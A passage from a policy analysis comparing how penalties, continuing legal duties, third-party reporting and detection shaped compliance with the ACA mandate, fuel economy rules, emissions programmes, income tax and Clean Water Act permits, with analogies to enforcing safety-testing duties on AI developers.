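This is the best evidence that the payment itself mattered. It partly answers Frean and colleagues, because households did notice the amount once penalties were higher and had appeared on a tax return. It is weaker evidence about the duty, because some exemptions lifted only the penalty, according to the Congressional Research Service. In those cases, people on both sides of the exemption cutoff had the same legal duty but faced different penalties.

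Goldin and colleagues studied a randomised trial instead. The IRS identified 4.5 million households that had paid a penalty for 2015 and sent letters to 3.9 million of them, chosen at random, mostly in January 2017. The letter reminded them of that penalty, described the penalty and the cost of insurance for 2017, and explained how to look for a plan.

Among people who had been uninsured for part of 2016, the IRS letter raised the share with any coverage in 2017 by 1.3 percentage points. Among those who had been uninsured throughout the first eleven months of 2016, it raised the share by 1.8 points from a base of 27%. Every 87 letters, which cost about $43 to print and mail, led to one extra year of coverage. The effect faded only partly over two years. Goldin and colleagues also found fewer deaths among previously uninsured people aged 45 to 64, but could not estimate that effect precisely.

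The letter changed neither the duty nor the penalty. It worked because some people had not known about the penalty, had forgotten it or had not realised they could afford a plan. The penalty was a single line on a tax return that software or an accountant often completed, and people paid it in spring, months before they next had to choose a plan. That helps explain why a penalty can have less effect than its size suggests. The trial doesn't show which part of the letter worked. It also can't measure the effect of the duty, because the households without letters were under the same duty.

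### Forecasts and what followed

CBO predicted in 2017 that repealing the mandate would leave 4 million more people uninsured in 2019 and 13 million more in 2027. It warned that improved methods would probably give smaller numbers, and in 2018 it cut the estimate by about a third. Fiedler calculates that the revised estimate is 8.7 million more uninsured people in the long run.

Eibner and Nowak, of the research organisation RAND, showed how much such forecasts depended on assumptions about people's motives. When they varied the assumptions in RAND's insurance market model about people's desire to comply, beliefs about enforcement and inertia, the estimated loss of coverage from removing the penalty ranged from 2.8 million to 13 million people. Surveys that asked insured people about their plans did not narrow the range. In two 2018 surveys that Fiedler cites, 7% of people with individually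 bought insurance nationwide said they would drop it without the mandate, compared with 18% in California.

Coverage fell in 2019. According to *Changes in Coverage and Cost-Related Delays in Care for Latino Individuals*, the uninsured share of adults in one federal survey rose from 12.3% in 2016–18 to 15.0% in 2019. This is a simple comparison of two periods, and the survey's administrators redesigned its questionnaire in 2019. The Census Bureau's larger American Community Survey counted about 29.6 million uninsured people that year, only about 1 million more than in 2018.

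Other policy changes probably caused part of the increase in 2019, which would make the penalty's own effect even smaller. For example, the federal budget for advertising ACA insurance fell from $100 million in 2017 to $10 million in 2018, according to Goldin and colleagues, which would have reduced enrolment even with the penalty in place.

However, 2019 was too early to see the full effect. Fiedler had expected much of the loss of coverage to take several years, because many people did not know the penalty was gone and would not file a tax return without it until spring 2020. By then the pandemic had begun. Congress stopped states from removing people from Medicaid and, in 2021, made insurance subsidies more generous. By 2023 about 26 million people were uninsured, fewer than in 2018. CBO's forecast of 13 million more uninsured people in 2027 assumed no other policy changes, so the later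 totals can't confirm or refute it.

*The role of nonfinancial factors*, a review of CBO's insurance projections, concludes that the mandate raised coverage only slightly, and much less than CBO had expected. It reports that people responded more to premiums, which were certain and due soon, than to the penalty, which came later and might not be enforced. CBO had assumed that people respond more strongly to penalties than to subsidies, which may be one reason its forecasts were too high.

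### States that kept or restored a penalty

A small fall in coverage after 2019 could mean that the legal duty alone kept people insured, or that the mandate never had much influence on them. National totals can't show which explanation is right, but comparing states can help.

Massachusetts still enforced the mandate from its 2006 health reform. New Jersey and Washington, D.C. introduced penalties for 2019, and California and Rhode Island followed in 2020. The federal duty still applied in every state, so the main difference was whether residents also faced a state duty with a penalty. If the federal duty were enough, the state penalties should have had little effect.

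American University's *Repeal of ACA Mandate Linked to Rise in Uninsurance Levels* describes a 2022 article in which the health economist Aparna Soni compared the two groups of states. Soni concluded that people respond to financial incentives when they decide whether to enrol, and that state mandates may reduce the number who become uninsured, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New Healthcare Economics Study Results from American University Described*. The comparison suggests that a mandate with a penalty works better than one without, but it isn't conclusive. States that chose to restore a mandate may also have worked harder to enrol people, and a new state law renews people's sense of obligation as well as the penalty.

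The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, published a forecast that penalties in every state would cut the number of uninsured people by 3.9 million in 2019 and 7.5 million in 2022. Those figures are probably too high, because the forecast's model predates the evidence that people responded weakly to the federal penalty.

In 2019, neither California nor the federal government charged a penalty for going without health insurance. *Assessment of Churn in Coverage Among California's Health Insurance Marketplace Enrollees* found that only 1.3% of subsidised customers due to renew their marketplace plans for that year went uninsured. Those who knew the penalty had been repealed were 1.7 percentage points more likely to go uninsured than those who did not. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that some customers stayed because they thought the penalty still applied.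 Most of the rest had a better reason to stay, since the government was paying part of their premium.

### How much the bare duty achieved

Without a penalty, the mandate probably kept few people insured. Nobody has found a large group that continued buying insurance after 2018 because the law still required it. The studies that found people wanted to comply with the mandate used data from years when a penalty was in force, so they may have measured a dislike of fines instead.

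The US case is an unfavorable test of a duty without a penalty, however, because politicians and reporters said the mandate had been repealed when only its penalty had been removed. Even Fiedler calls the change a repeal of the mandate, for simplicity. People who believed the mandate was gone could not feel bound by it. A legislature that kept a duty without a penalty and told people so might get more compliance than the United States did after 2018.

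Eibner and Nowak's review of other countries gives a rough idea of how well the alternatives work. Australia adds a surcharge to the taxes of higher-income people who have no private health insurance, which is close to a tax without a duty to buy insurance. One study found that it raised enrolment by about 15%. Switzerland and the Netherlands go further than a penalty by automatically enrolling people who fail to buy insurance, and typically fewer than 2% of their residents are uninsured. Both countries had nearly universal coverage before their mandates, so these figures don't prove that automatic enrolment raised coverage. But automatic enrolment does remove the option of paying to stay uninsured, as a stop order would remove the option of paying to release an untested AI model.

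### Why companies may differ

A frontier developer's lawyers would know, without being sent a letter, the size of the penalty, its enforcement record and the date on which the legislature cut it to zero. The developer would therefore not share the confusion that kept some households insured in 2019, and if it cared only about money, it would respond to the cut at once. Its lawyers would also know that the duty remained, and with it the directors' liability under Delaware law, so a duty without a penalty would put legal pressure on a company that it never put on families.

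Health insurance mainly protects the person who buys it, and many Americans would have bought it without any mandate. An AI developer, by contrast, pays the whole cost of a safety test, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. High coverage after 2018 is therefore weak evidence that companies would keep testing once stopping had no consequences for them.

The insurance mandate was also easier to enforce than AI safety requirements. The IRS received a record of each person's coverage from a third party and could take the penalty from a tax refund it already held. An AI regulator often has only the developer's word that a test took place, at least until independent audits such as those in Illinois begin. If *q* was under one half for households even with third-party reporting, it could easily be lower for AI developers without it.

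Under CBO's formula, even if California collected its $1 million maximum penalty every time, a developer would run a $10 million test only if the non-financial term, including any private benefit from the test, were worth at least $9 million.

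## Vehicle and emissions rules that companies can pay to miss

Federal Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards require each manufacturer's new vehicles sold in the United States to reach a set average number of miles per gallon (mpg). For more than forty years, until 2025, a manufacturer that fell short could pay a fixed penalty for each tenth of an mpg it missed by. Unlike the households that forgot about the health insurance penalty, these companies knew what a shortfall would cost and could weigh that against the cost of complying.

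By contrast, two large emissions trading programmes require a polluter that misses its target to pay and also make up the shortfall. Comparing the two kinds of rule gives some idea of what the duty to make up the shortfall adds to the effect of a payment.

### The price of a tenth of a mile per gallon

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the fuel economy programme, sets separate standards for a manufacturer's domestic cars, imported cars and light trucks. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* section, the penalty for each fleet is

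*r* × 10(*S* − *A*) × *N*, less any credits.

Here *S* is the standard in miles per gallon, *A* is the fleet's average, *N* is the number of vehicles and *r* is the dollar rate for each tenth of a mile per gallon. NHTSA (2016) gave the example of a company that makes a million light trucks averaging 19.7 mpg against a standard of 20. The trucks miss the standard by three tenths of a mile per gallon, so at the old rate of $5.50 the company owes $16.5 million, or $16.50 a truck. At the later rate of $14 it would owe $42 million.

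A manufacturer that beats a standard earns credits. According to NHTSA's *CAFE Public Information Center*, the manufacturer can apply them to the next five model years or the previous three, move them to another of its fleets or, since model year 2011, sell them to a rival. The penalty caps the price of a credit, since no company would pay $20 to avoid a $14 penalty.

A manufacturer that falls below the fuel economy standard legally violates it, so the payment is a penalty, not a tax. In practice it worked as a priced penalty, because a manufacturer could settle the model year by paying, without having to make up the shortfall later. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), the carmakers' trade group, wrote that, unlike most federal civil penalties, paying this one was "a legitimate compliance option". It added that NHTSA had listed payment among the programme's "compliance flexibilities".

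### Who paid and who did not

Some companies paid fines almost every year. The table adds up the fines listed in NHTSA's *Summary of CAFE Fines Collected* (2012), which covers model years 1983 to 2010.

| Manufacturer | Model years with a fine | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz, including DaimlerChrysler | 23 | $333 million |
| BMW | 20 | $245 million |
| Porsche | 26 | $65 million |
| All other companies that paid | Varies | $176 million |
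| Ford, General Motors, Toyota, Honda | 0 | $0 |

Porsche paid fuel economy penalties for every model year from 1985 to 2010, and BMW for every one from 1987 to 2006. The penalties were small for a maker of expensive cars. At $5.50 for each tenth of a mile per gallon, missing the standard by 5 mpg cost $275 a car. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Penalties* (2025) attributes the choice to pay to the ample profit margins on less efficient vehicles.

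The list of fines doesn't show why some companies paid none. They may have used credits to cover years when their own vehicles missed a standard. They may also have found the standards cheaper to meet, because a mass-market manufacturer can balance its large vehicles with small ones. Or their boards may have treated the standards as laws they had to obey, as Delaware's duty of loyalty would encourage.

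The next decision by General Motors (GM) favours the explanation based on cost. The company had gone 40 years without a fine and had planned to use credits for its latest shortfall, but it chose to pay instead, according to Insurance Journal (2023). GM said that paying civil penalties was one of the ways it might "comply" with increasingly strict rules. If a sense of legal duty had kept GM from paying before, it no longer did so once the standards became tougher.

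Schwab (2025), in *Trump regulators to zero out fuel economy fines dating to 2022*, reported that GM paid about $128 million for model years 2016 and 2017, and that Fiat Chrysler, now part of Stellantis, owed close to $583 million for 2016 to 2020. Ford still had no fines. The GM and Fiat Chrysler penalties total about $711 million for five model years, compared with $819 million from the whole industry for the 28 model years to 2010.

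The payments also came late. In the first half of 2024, Stellantis paid $112 million for its 2019 models and $78 million for its 2020 models, according to Transport Topics' *Stellantis Forks Out $190 Million in US Fuel Economy Fines* (2024). At a 10% return on capital, a five-year delay reduces the present cost of a $14 penalty to about $8.70.

The higher rate was in doubt for years. NHTSA adopted the $14 rate in July 2016, and two trade groups objected that carmakers had already set their product plans for the 2017 and 2018 model years using the old penalty. The objection was self-interested, but it indicates that companies considered the rate when they designed cars. NHTSA agreed to wait until model year 2019, then tried under a new administration to delay the increase and to cancel it. A federal appeals court struck down both attempts. In April 2022, NHTSA settled on $14 and applied it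 retroactively from model year 2019. Carmakers had therefore built three years of vehicles without knowing which rate applied, so their record for those years is poor evidence of how they respond to a higher penalty.

### A standard with a penalty of zero

On 4 July 2025, Congress cut the penalty's statutory base rate from $5 to $0.00. It also cut the maximum rate NHTSA could set from $10 to $0.00, so the agency can't bring the penalty back on its own. The change applies to every model year for which NHTSA had not yet notified a manufacturer of a penalty, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. NHTSA confirmed in a letter to carmakers that the change goes back to model year 2022.

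The fuel economy standards stayed in force, and the statute and its regulations did not otherwise change, according to the law firm Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*. Like the health insurance mandate after 2018, the standards became a legal requirement with no financial penalty, but they applied to large companies.

The market for credits reacted within weeks. Tesla, which earns many credits because it makes only electric cars, sold $2.8 billion of credits in 2024 across all regulatory programmes. Its finance chief told investors that the zero penalty would affect new credit sales and lower revenue, according to CFO Dive (2025). CBT News reported that Tesla had cut its expected credit revenue by $1.1 billion. Rivian, a smaller electric vehicle maker, earned 6.5% of its revenue from credits in the first half of 2025 and expected to sell no more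 that year.

Carmakers that bought credits had been spending far more on them than on fines. GM had spent at least $3.5 billion on credits since 2022, and Ford had agreed to buy about $4.3 billion of them, according to EVXL's *Rivian Faces $100 Million Revenue Loss as Fuel Economy Credit Program Stalls* (2025). GM's figure includes credits bought under rules around the world, so American fuel economy credits account for only part of it.

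Carmakers should have kept buying credits after July 2025 if they had been buying them because the law required them to meet the standard. Stephanie Brinley, an analyst at S&P, told Schwab that she "wouldn't buy a credit now" unless she had to. The collapse in credit buying is the best evidence so far that a legal duty without a penalty does little to make large companies comply.

The end of the penalty isn't a clean test, though, because NHTSA also stopped issuing the compliance letters that companies need to complete a credit sale. Carmakers that still wanted to buy credits may have been unable to. An agency spokesperson said the letters would resume once NHTSA had finished revising the standards, according to *Rivian warns of $100 million revenue hit* (2025). Without the letters, there is also no official count of how many fleets have fallen short since the penalty ended.

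Stellantis's accounts for the first half of 2025 included a charge of €3.3 billion, "primarily related to" cancelled programmes, impaired vehicle platforms, restructuring and the net effect of ending the penalty, Fortune (2025) reported. Its announcement grouped these items together, so it is unclear from the total how much the penalty mattered to its plans.

### Weaker standards and weaker demand

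The government was dismantling the standards at the same time. On 28 January 2025, the Transportation Secretary ordered an immediate review of every standard from model year 2022 onwards, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn. That was five months before Congress removed the penalty, so carmakers had reason to expect weaker rules whatever happened to the fines.

NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) rewrote the fuel economy standards for model years 2022 to 2031. The agency's head signed the rule on 25 September 2026, and it took effect on 30 November. According to National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026), NHTSA expects the new standards to require an average of 34.9 mpg in model year 2031, down from 49.3 mpg under the old standards, and manufacturers may no longer trade credits earned from model year 2028 onwards.

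The old standards thus remained in force with a zero penalty for almost 17 months. Because the new standards apply retroactively from 2022, a fleet that missed the old target during that time may now count as compliant. A rise in the official compliance rate for those years would not show whether the cars had improved.

NHTSA's estimates also allow a rough check on whether the old penalty ever exceeded the cost of complying. The agency expects the weaker standards to save about $1,290 a vehicle. A carmaker that stayed at 34.9 mpg under the old standard for 2031 would miss it by 144 tenths of a mile per gallon. Paying the penalty would be cheaper than improving its cars at $5.50 a tenth, when it would owe $792 a vehicle, but not at $14, when it would owe $2,016. Those are industry averages, and buyers may pay extra for an efficient car, but the calculation suggests that the increase to $14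 could have given carmakers a financial reason to comply.

Carmakers changed their product plans after July 2025. By October 2025, GM was ending production of its electric van and Stellantis was relying more heavily on its large Hemi petrol engines, according to KIOS's *Automakers take a hit from tariffs, but some still see strong earnings* (2025). Stocktwits' *Zero To Sixty* (2026) reported that Ford sold 80% fewer electric vehicles in the United States in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and GM sold 62% fewer.

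Most of that fall probably has other causes. Buyers rushed to use a $7,500 federal tax credit before it expired at the end of September 2025, which inflated the figures for the earlier quarter. Tariffs and looser emissions rules also changed which vehicles made money. Not every company retreated. Rivian delivered a record number of vehicles in the same quarter, and Stocktwits reported in October 2026 that Ford still planned to launch a cheap electric pickup in late 2027.

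New models take years to develop, so a carmaker also has to guess whether a later Congress will restore the penalty. Brinley thought this made ignoring the standards risky, and the carmakers' conduct supports that view. In November 2026 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation went to court to defend the weaker standards against a challenge by California, New York and others. It argued that losing them would endanger investment planning for hundreds of new models, according to Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* (2026). Companies would be unlikely to fight over a standard they expected never to carry a penalty again. But they may be concerned about future fines rather than the duty itself.

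### Fees for engines that miss the standard

The US Clean Air Act offers truck makers a more explicit option to pay. A manufacturer normally can't sell a heavy-duty engine unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that the engine meets emissions standards. Under section 206(g) of the act, EPA must certify an engine that exceeds a standard if the manufacturer pays a nonconformance penalty.

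Despite its name, this payment is close to a tax with no duty to meet the standard, because a manufacturer that pays may lawfully sell the engine. But the act attaches conditions that an ordinary tax would lack. EPA must base the fee on how far the engine exceeds the standard, raise it over time to encourage better engines, and set it so that companies that met the standard are not at a disadvantage. EPA also sets an upper limit on emissions, and a manufacturer whose engine exceeds it cannot get a certificate by paying the fee.

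Navistar, a truck and engine maker in Illinois, needed the option to pay more than any other company. Its rivals met the 2010 standard for nitrogen oxides by treating the exhaust with a catalyst, while Navistar recirculated exhaust gas through the engine and fell short. It used emissions credits to keep selling. In October 2011 it told EPA that the credits would probably run out within months and that it would then have to stop making its largest trucks in the United States, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

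EPA responded with a temporary rule in January 2012 that set a fee of up to $1,900 an engine (Heavy Duty Trucking, *EPA Sets Penalties for Emissions Non-Compliance*, 2012). The final rule in August doubled the maximum to about $3,800 (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Navistar Gets to Pay Penalties for Emissions Noncompliance, EPA Rules*, 2012). Rivals that had invested in meeting the standard sued, and a federal appeals court later set aside both rules on procedural grounds.

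Navistar was the only engine maker that had not yet met the standard, and it planned to sell engines with the catalyst from the following year, according to Transport Topics' *EPA Sets Rule Allowing Navistar to Sell 2010 Engines*. The fee therefore gave one late company more time and did not lead the whole industry to pay instead of complying, though Navistar's rivals had already met the standard before the fee existed. If EPA had instead ordered compliance and refused the certificates, every new engine on the market would have met the standard or drawn on credits, and Navistar would have stopped producing its largest trucks.

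Navistar faced a harsher penalty for selling engines without a certificate, but it came late. The government alleged that the company had sold 7,749 uncertified engines in 2010, and in 2021 Navistar agreed to pay $52 million, according to DieselNet's *Navistar to pay $52 million for emission violations in 2010 engines* (2021). The penalty was about $6,700 per engine, well above the lawful fee. Discounted at 10% a year over eleven years, however, it was equivalent to only about $2,350 per engine in 2010.

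The settlement also required Navistar to offset 10,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, so the company had to undo some of the harm as well as pay for it. Neither the fuel economy penalty nor the lawful fee requires a company to undo harm.

### Paying for a tonne and still owing it

Emissions trading applies the same principle automatically. A government issues a limited number of allowances, each permitting one tonne of pollution. A company can cut its emissions or buy allowances from others, but after each year it must hand over enough allowances to cover what it emitted.

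Under the US Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants, a plant that emits more than it is allowed to owes an automatic penalty for each excess ton. EPA's *Acid Rain Program* (2023) lists the penalty for 2024 as $4,928, the original $2,000 adjusted for inflation since 1989. It rises to about $5,200 for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025).

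Under the federal regulations, as reproduced by J. J. Keller (2025), a plant that makes the automatic payment must also offset its excess emissions by giving up allowances for a later year. EPA keeps its other enforcement powers, so it can still take further action against the plant.

The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which covers greenhouse gases, has a similar rule. The 2003 directive that created it sets a penalty of €100 for each tonne of emissions that a company fails to cover with allowances. The penalty has risen with inflation since 2013, and the company must still surrender the missing allowances the next year. National authorities publish the names of violators. They can also impose a form of stop order on airlines and shipping companies that persistently fail to comply, by banning an airline from operating or keeping a company's ships out of EU ports.

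Both systems measure emissions closely. Most large American power plants have instruments in their chimneys that record pollution continuously, and the operators send hourly figures to EPA. Every year, the agency compares each facility's emissions with its allowances, according to EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* (2023). In the EU, an independent verifier must check each company's annual report. El Estrecho Digital's *EU ETS emissions fall by 1.3% in 2025* (2026) reports that authorities had received verified figures for 7,064 industrial sites, 206 aircraft operators and 1,745 shipping operators by the March 2026 deadline.

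Reported compliance is nearly complete. Shipping companies joined the EU system in 2024 and met more than 99% of their surrender requirements for that year on time, according to the European Commission's carbon market report, as quoted by Agence Europe. In 2021, EPA recorded no emissions without allowances under two newer American sulphur dioxide programmes similar in design to the Acid Rain Program. The larger programme covered about 519,000 tons.

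These rates overstate the effect of the sanctions. Facilities in the larger American programme held almost 5.5 million allowances, more than ten times what they needed. In the smaller one, according to EPA, they held about 38 times what they needed. With that many allowances, compliance was easy whatever the penalty. Shipping companies also had an easy start, because they had to cover only 40% of their 2024 emissions.

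A power plant that buys allowances complies even if it has not cut its own emissions, because the limit applies to total emissions across the program. That works for pollutants that mix in the air, but an AI developer couldn't sensibly meet a duty to test its own model by buying proof that a rival had tested a different one.

### What the continuing duty adds

The ten AI developers in the earlier example faced a continuing duty with a 30% chance of a fine. To see how the result changes with detection, let *P* be the price of an allowance, *F* the penalty for a missing tonne and *q* the chance that the authority detects and punishes a shortfall. If paying ends the matter, a company buys the allowance when *P* is below *q*F. If it must also supply the allowance later, at the same price, it buys when *P* < *q*(F + *P*), which is the same as

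*P* < *q*F / (1 − *q*).

The table gives the highest allowance price at which compliance still pays, for a penalty of €100.

| Chance of detection and punishment | Penalty alone | Penalty and continuing duty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | €30 | €43 |
| 50% | €50 | €100 |
| 90% | €90 | €900 |
| 100% | €100 | Any price |

The effect of the continuing duty therefore depends heavily on measurement. If the authority catches three in ten violators, the duty raises the limit by less than half. If it catches every violator, companies can no longer pay instead of complying, because violators always owe the allowance as well as the penalty.

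The high penalties may have been enough on their own. Acid Rain allowances peaked at roughly $1,600 in late 2005, about half the penalty at the time. EU allowances briefly reached about €100 in February 2023, but the penalty, which rises with inflation, was higher by then. A company certain of being caught would have bought allowances even if paying the penalty had ended its obligation, because the allowances cost less. The continuing duty would matter most if the price stayed above the penalty for a long period, which has not yet happened in either market.

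Measurement alone does not explain the difference between carmakers and power plants. Manufacturers report their fuel economy and EPA verifies the final figures, so a carmaker that missed the standard could expect NHTSA to know. Porsche still paid penalties for 26 model years in a row. The government could calculate the penalty accurately, but it was too low to change what Porsche built.

That leaves the size of the penalty and the continuing duty, but comparing these programmes can't separate their effects because the two changed together. No programme imposed the duty on only some companies or added it partway through. The companies also differ in how quickly they can comply, since a power plant can buy an allowance in a day while a carmaker may need years to redesign an engine. Legislators may also have imposed the duty where they expected companies to meet it easily.

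The duty's value also depends on whether late compliance repairs the harm. If a plant emits an extra ton of sulphur dioxide this year and gives up an allowance next year, total pollution over the two years hardly changes. A carmaker could in principle make up a shortfall later with a more efficient fleet. An AI developer that runs a missed test after release may still find a danger in time to withdraw the model, but it can't undo harm the model has already caused or recover stolen copies.

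## How inspection, reporting and fines change compliance

The US government could calculate exactly how far Porsche's cars missed the fuel economy standard. Most regulators know much less about the companies they oversee, and they can't penalize a breach that nobody discovers. The US income tax is a good test of how much discovery matters, because the same legal duty covers nearly all income, but employers and banks report only some of it to the government.

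People have a legal duty to declare their income and pay the tax they owe, so income tax records show how well they obey a mandate rather than how they respond to a charge on lawful conduct.

### Income that somebody else reports

The tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. Barry Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS projected a gap of $696 billion for 2022, or 15% of all federal tax owed. About $90 billion of that would come in late or through enforcement.

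The average conceals enormous differences between kinds of income. The table uses figures from the IRS's *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2023).

| Kind of income | What the IRS receives from others | Share misreported, 2014–16 | Tax lost, projected for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | A report, and the tax itself | 1% | $9 billion |
| Pensions, interest, dividends and some benefits | A report | 6% | $22 billion |
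| Partnership income and capital gains | A partial report | 15% | $94 billion |
| Sole proprietors', farm and rental income | Little or nothing | 55% | $167 billion |

The misreporting rate is the net amount of income taxpayers left out, divided by the amount they should have declared. At 55%, they declare about $45 of every $100 they should.

The legal duty and the penalties are broadly the same for every row, but the chance of getting caught differs. Suppose hiding some income saves a taxpayer $1,000 in tax, and the penalty for fraud is 75% of the tax. If audits catch one such taxpayer in a hundred, the expected cost of hiding the income, counting both the tax and the penalty, is $17.50. If the IRS already has a report from the payer and its computers catch nine in ten, the expected cost is $1,575. Withholding goes further, because the employer sends the tax to the government before the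 worker receives the wage.

Some of the gap between 1% and 55% has other causes. A shopkeeper has to work out which expenses are deductible and can make honest mistakes that an employee can't. People who want to evade tax may also choose work that pays in cash. *Tax Fraud* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimates that fraud costs between $116 billion and $304 billion a year. Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds* puts this at about 2% to 6% of tax owed. The head of the IRS thinks even this estimate counts too much ordinary error as fraud. A larger penalty would do little to reduce honest errors.

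A Danish experiment gives better evidence that reporting itself makes the difference. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), officials thoroughly audited a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and, the next year, sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection from both halves. Evasion was close to zero for income that a third party had reported and substantial for income that people reported themselves. The audits and letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, because people already declared almost all of it.

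### How the IRS estimates what it cannot see

The estimates for individuals start with audits of randomly chosen tax returns. Since auditors miss some income, the IRS uses the results of the most successful ones to estimate how much the others overlooked. According to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024), adding this undetected income makes the final estimates two to four times as large as the auditors' own findings, which means that half to three quarters of the estimated underreporting is income no auditor found.

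The 55% rate depends heavily on this correction, but even a quarter of that rate would be about 14%, so the correction alone doesn't explain the contrast with wages. The figures are probably too low for partnerships and offshore accounts, where the IRS doubts that even its best examiners find everything.

CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, from a budget research group, notes that voluntary compliance has stayed at around 85% since 2014–16. But for most of the underreporting in later years, the IRS applied old compliance rates to new tax returns. For large corporations, the rate comes from audits of tax years 2005 to 2011. The later figures are therefore not evidence of steady behaviour, because a real fall in honesty would hardly have shown up in them.

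The next tax gap estimate was due in autumn 2025, but the 2022 figure was still the latest in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). The delay is unfortunate because the IRS's recent staff losses are something like an experiment in weaker enforcement. The agency lost almost 10,000 audit and collection staff between fiscal 2024 and January 2026, and its revenue from audits fell by 35% in fiscal 2025, to $6.5 billion, as CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports. New audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell by 26%.

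Total federal tax receipts nevertheless rose by 4.2% that year. Withholding probably limited the effect of losing auditors, since it collects tax on wages without them. But growth and inflation also raise receipts, and people may take years to notice that audits have become rarer.

Outside auditors could give an AI regulator an independent record, like the one the IRS has for wages, but only if the auditors report honestly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit, whatever the true level.

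Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement among 473 of these plants. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but it suggests that Illinois's AI audits will reveal much less if auditors depend on the developers for their next contract.

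### When no report arrives

The Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution, is an example of mandates on companies and towns. A factory or sewage works needs a permit to discharge into a river, and the permit limits each pollutant. About 60,000 facilities must measure their own discharges and report the results.

Breaches of Clean Water Act permits have long been common, though the measured rate depends on what counts as a breach. GAO's *Wastewater Dischargers Are Not Complying With EPA Pollution Control Permits* (1983) estimated that 82% of the major dischargers sampled in six states exceeded a monthly limit at least once in 18 months. EPA now tracks "significant noncompliance", a narrower measure that covers large exceedances and missing reports. GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2021) reported that 29.4% of facilities with individual permits were in significant noncompliance at some point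 in fiscal 2018, and 20.3% by the quarterly measure. Because the measures differ, the 1983 estimate can't be compared with the later figures to show a trend.

The 20.3% figure had fallen to 9.3% by fiscal 2023, according to EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*. EPA had pressed the states to pursue the worst violators, helped small sewage works with technical problems and brought some cases itself. In one of those cases, a food company was fined $230,000 for 120 violations, or about $1,900 each.

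It is hard to tell how much of that fall reflects less pollution in rivers, because facilities most often count as significantly noncompliant when their reports are missing from EPA's database. Sometimes the facility never sent a report. In other cases, the state received the report but forwarded it with a code that the database rejected.

If 10 of 100 plants pollute far above their limits and another 10 run cleanly but lose their reports in a faulty transfer, the official violation rate would be 20%. Repairing the transfer would lower it to 10% without changing any plant's discharge. Missing data can also hide violations, because EPA's calculation leaves out permits it lacks the information to judge. In February 2021, only about 71% of facilities had complete records. The share successfully sending discharge data ranged from 5% in Wisconsin to 99% in Florida, and GAO concluded that nobody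 could tell whether compliance or reporting had improved.

The recent figures are more reliable than the trend. By the end of fiscal 2022, EPA had complete data for 44,015 of roughly 46,000 individual permits. Electronic reporting, which a 2015 rule required, made this possible. Before that, EPA could not calculate a reliable rate for all the permits, according to WaterWorld's *EPA announces major improvement in CWA compliance*.

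Under the water rules, discharge reports are due on a schedule whether or not anything has gone wrong, so a missing report is a visible breach. An AI developer in California or New York, however, has to report an incident only after one occurs, so a year without reports may mean that the developer had no incidents or that it hid several.

### What one fine teaches the other mills

Regulators fine the worst offenders, so the companies with the most fines often have the worst records, and violation rates alone can't show whether fines work. Shimshack and Ward (2005) dealt with this problem in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* by looking mainly at companies that had not been fined.

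Shimshack and Ward followed just over 200 large American pulp and paper mills, month by month, in the years up to 1996. Each mill reported its discharges of two common pollutants. They compared each mill's violations with the fines that it and other mills in the same state had received in the previous year. One additional fine cut the state's violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. Almost all of the reduction came from mills learning that the regulator was willing to punish, including mills that had not been fined themselves.

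Non-monetary sanctions, such as formal notices and administrative orders, had no detectable effect on compliance. This is one of the few direct findings on whether an order needs the threat of a fine to be effective, and in this case it apparently did. However, the notices were not stop orders, so a mill that ignored one could normally keep operating.

In a later paper, *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (2008), Shimshack and Ward found that a fine also reduced total discharges by about 7%, partly because mills already within their limits cut further. A mill can't control its discharges perfectly, so a manager who fears a fine leaves a margin for accidents.

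The main weakness is that states do not issue fines at random. A state that starts fining mills may also be toughening its enforcement in other ways, which could make fines look more effective than they are. The mills also reported their own discharges. If fines made some of them falsify their reports, the figures would show an improvement that had not happened.

Regulators also received a discharge report from each mill, so they already knew about most violations. Mills didn't know whether regulators would act, and a fine showed every mill in the state that they would. In Harrington's inspection model, the leverage similarly comes from what a company expects to happen next.

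Other developers would also learn from the first fine against an AI developer, but if the fine were California's maximum, they might mainly learn that it is less than the cost of a test.

### Publicity and inspection

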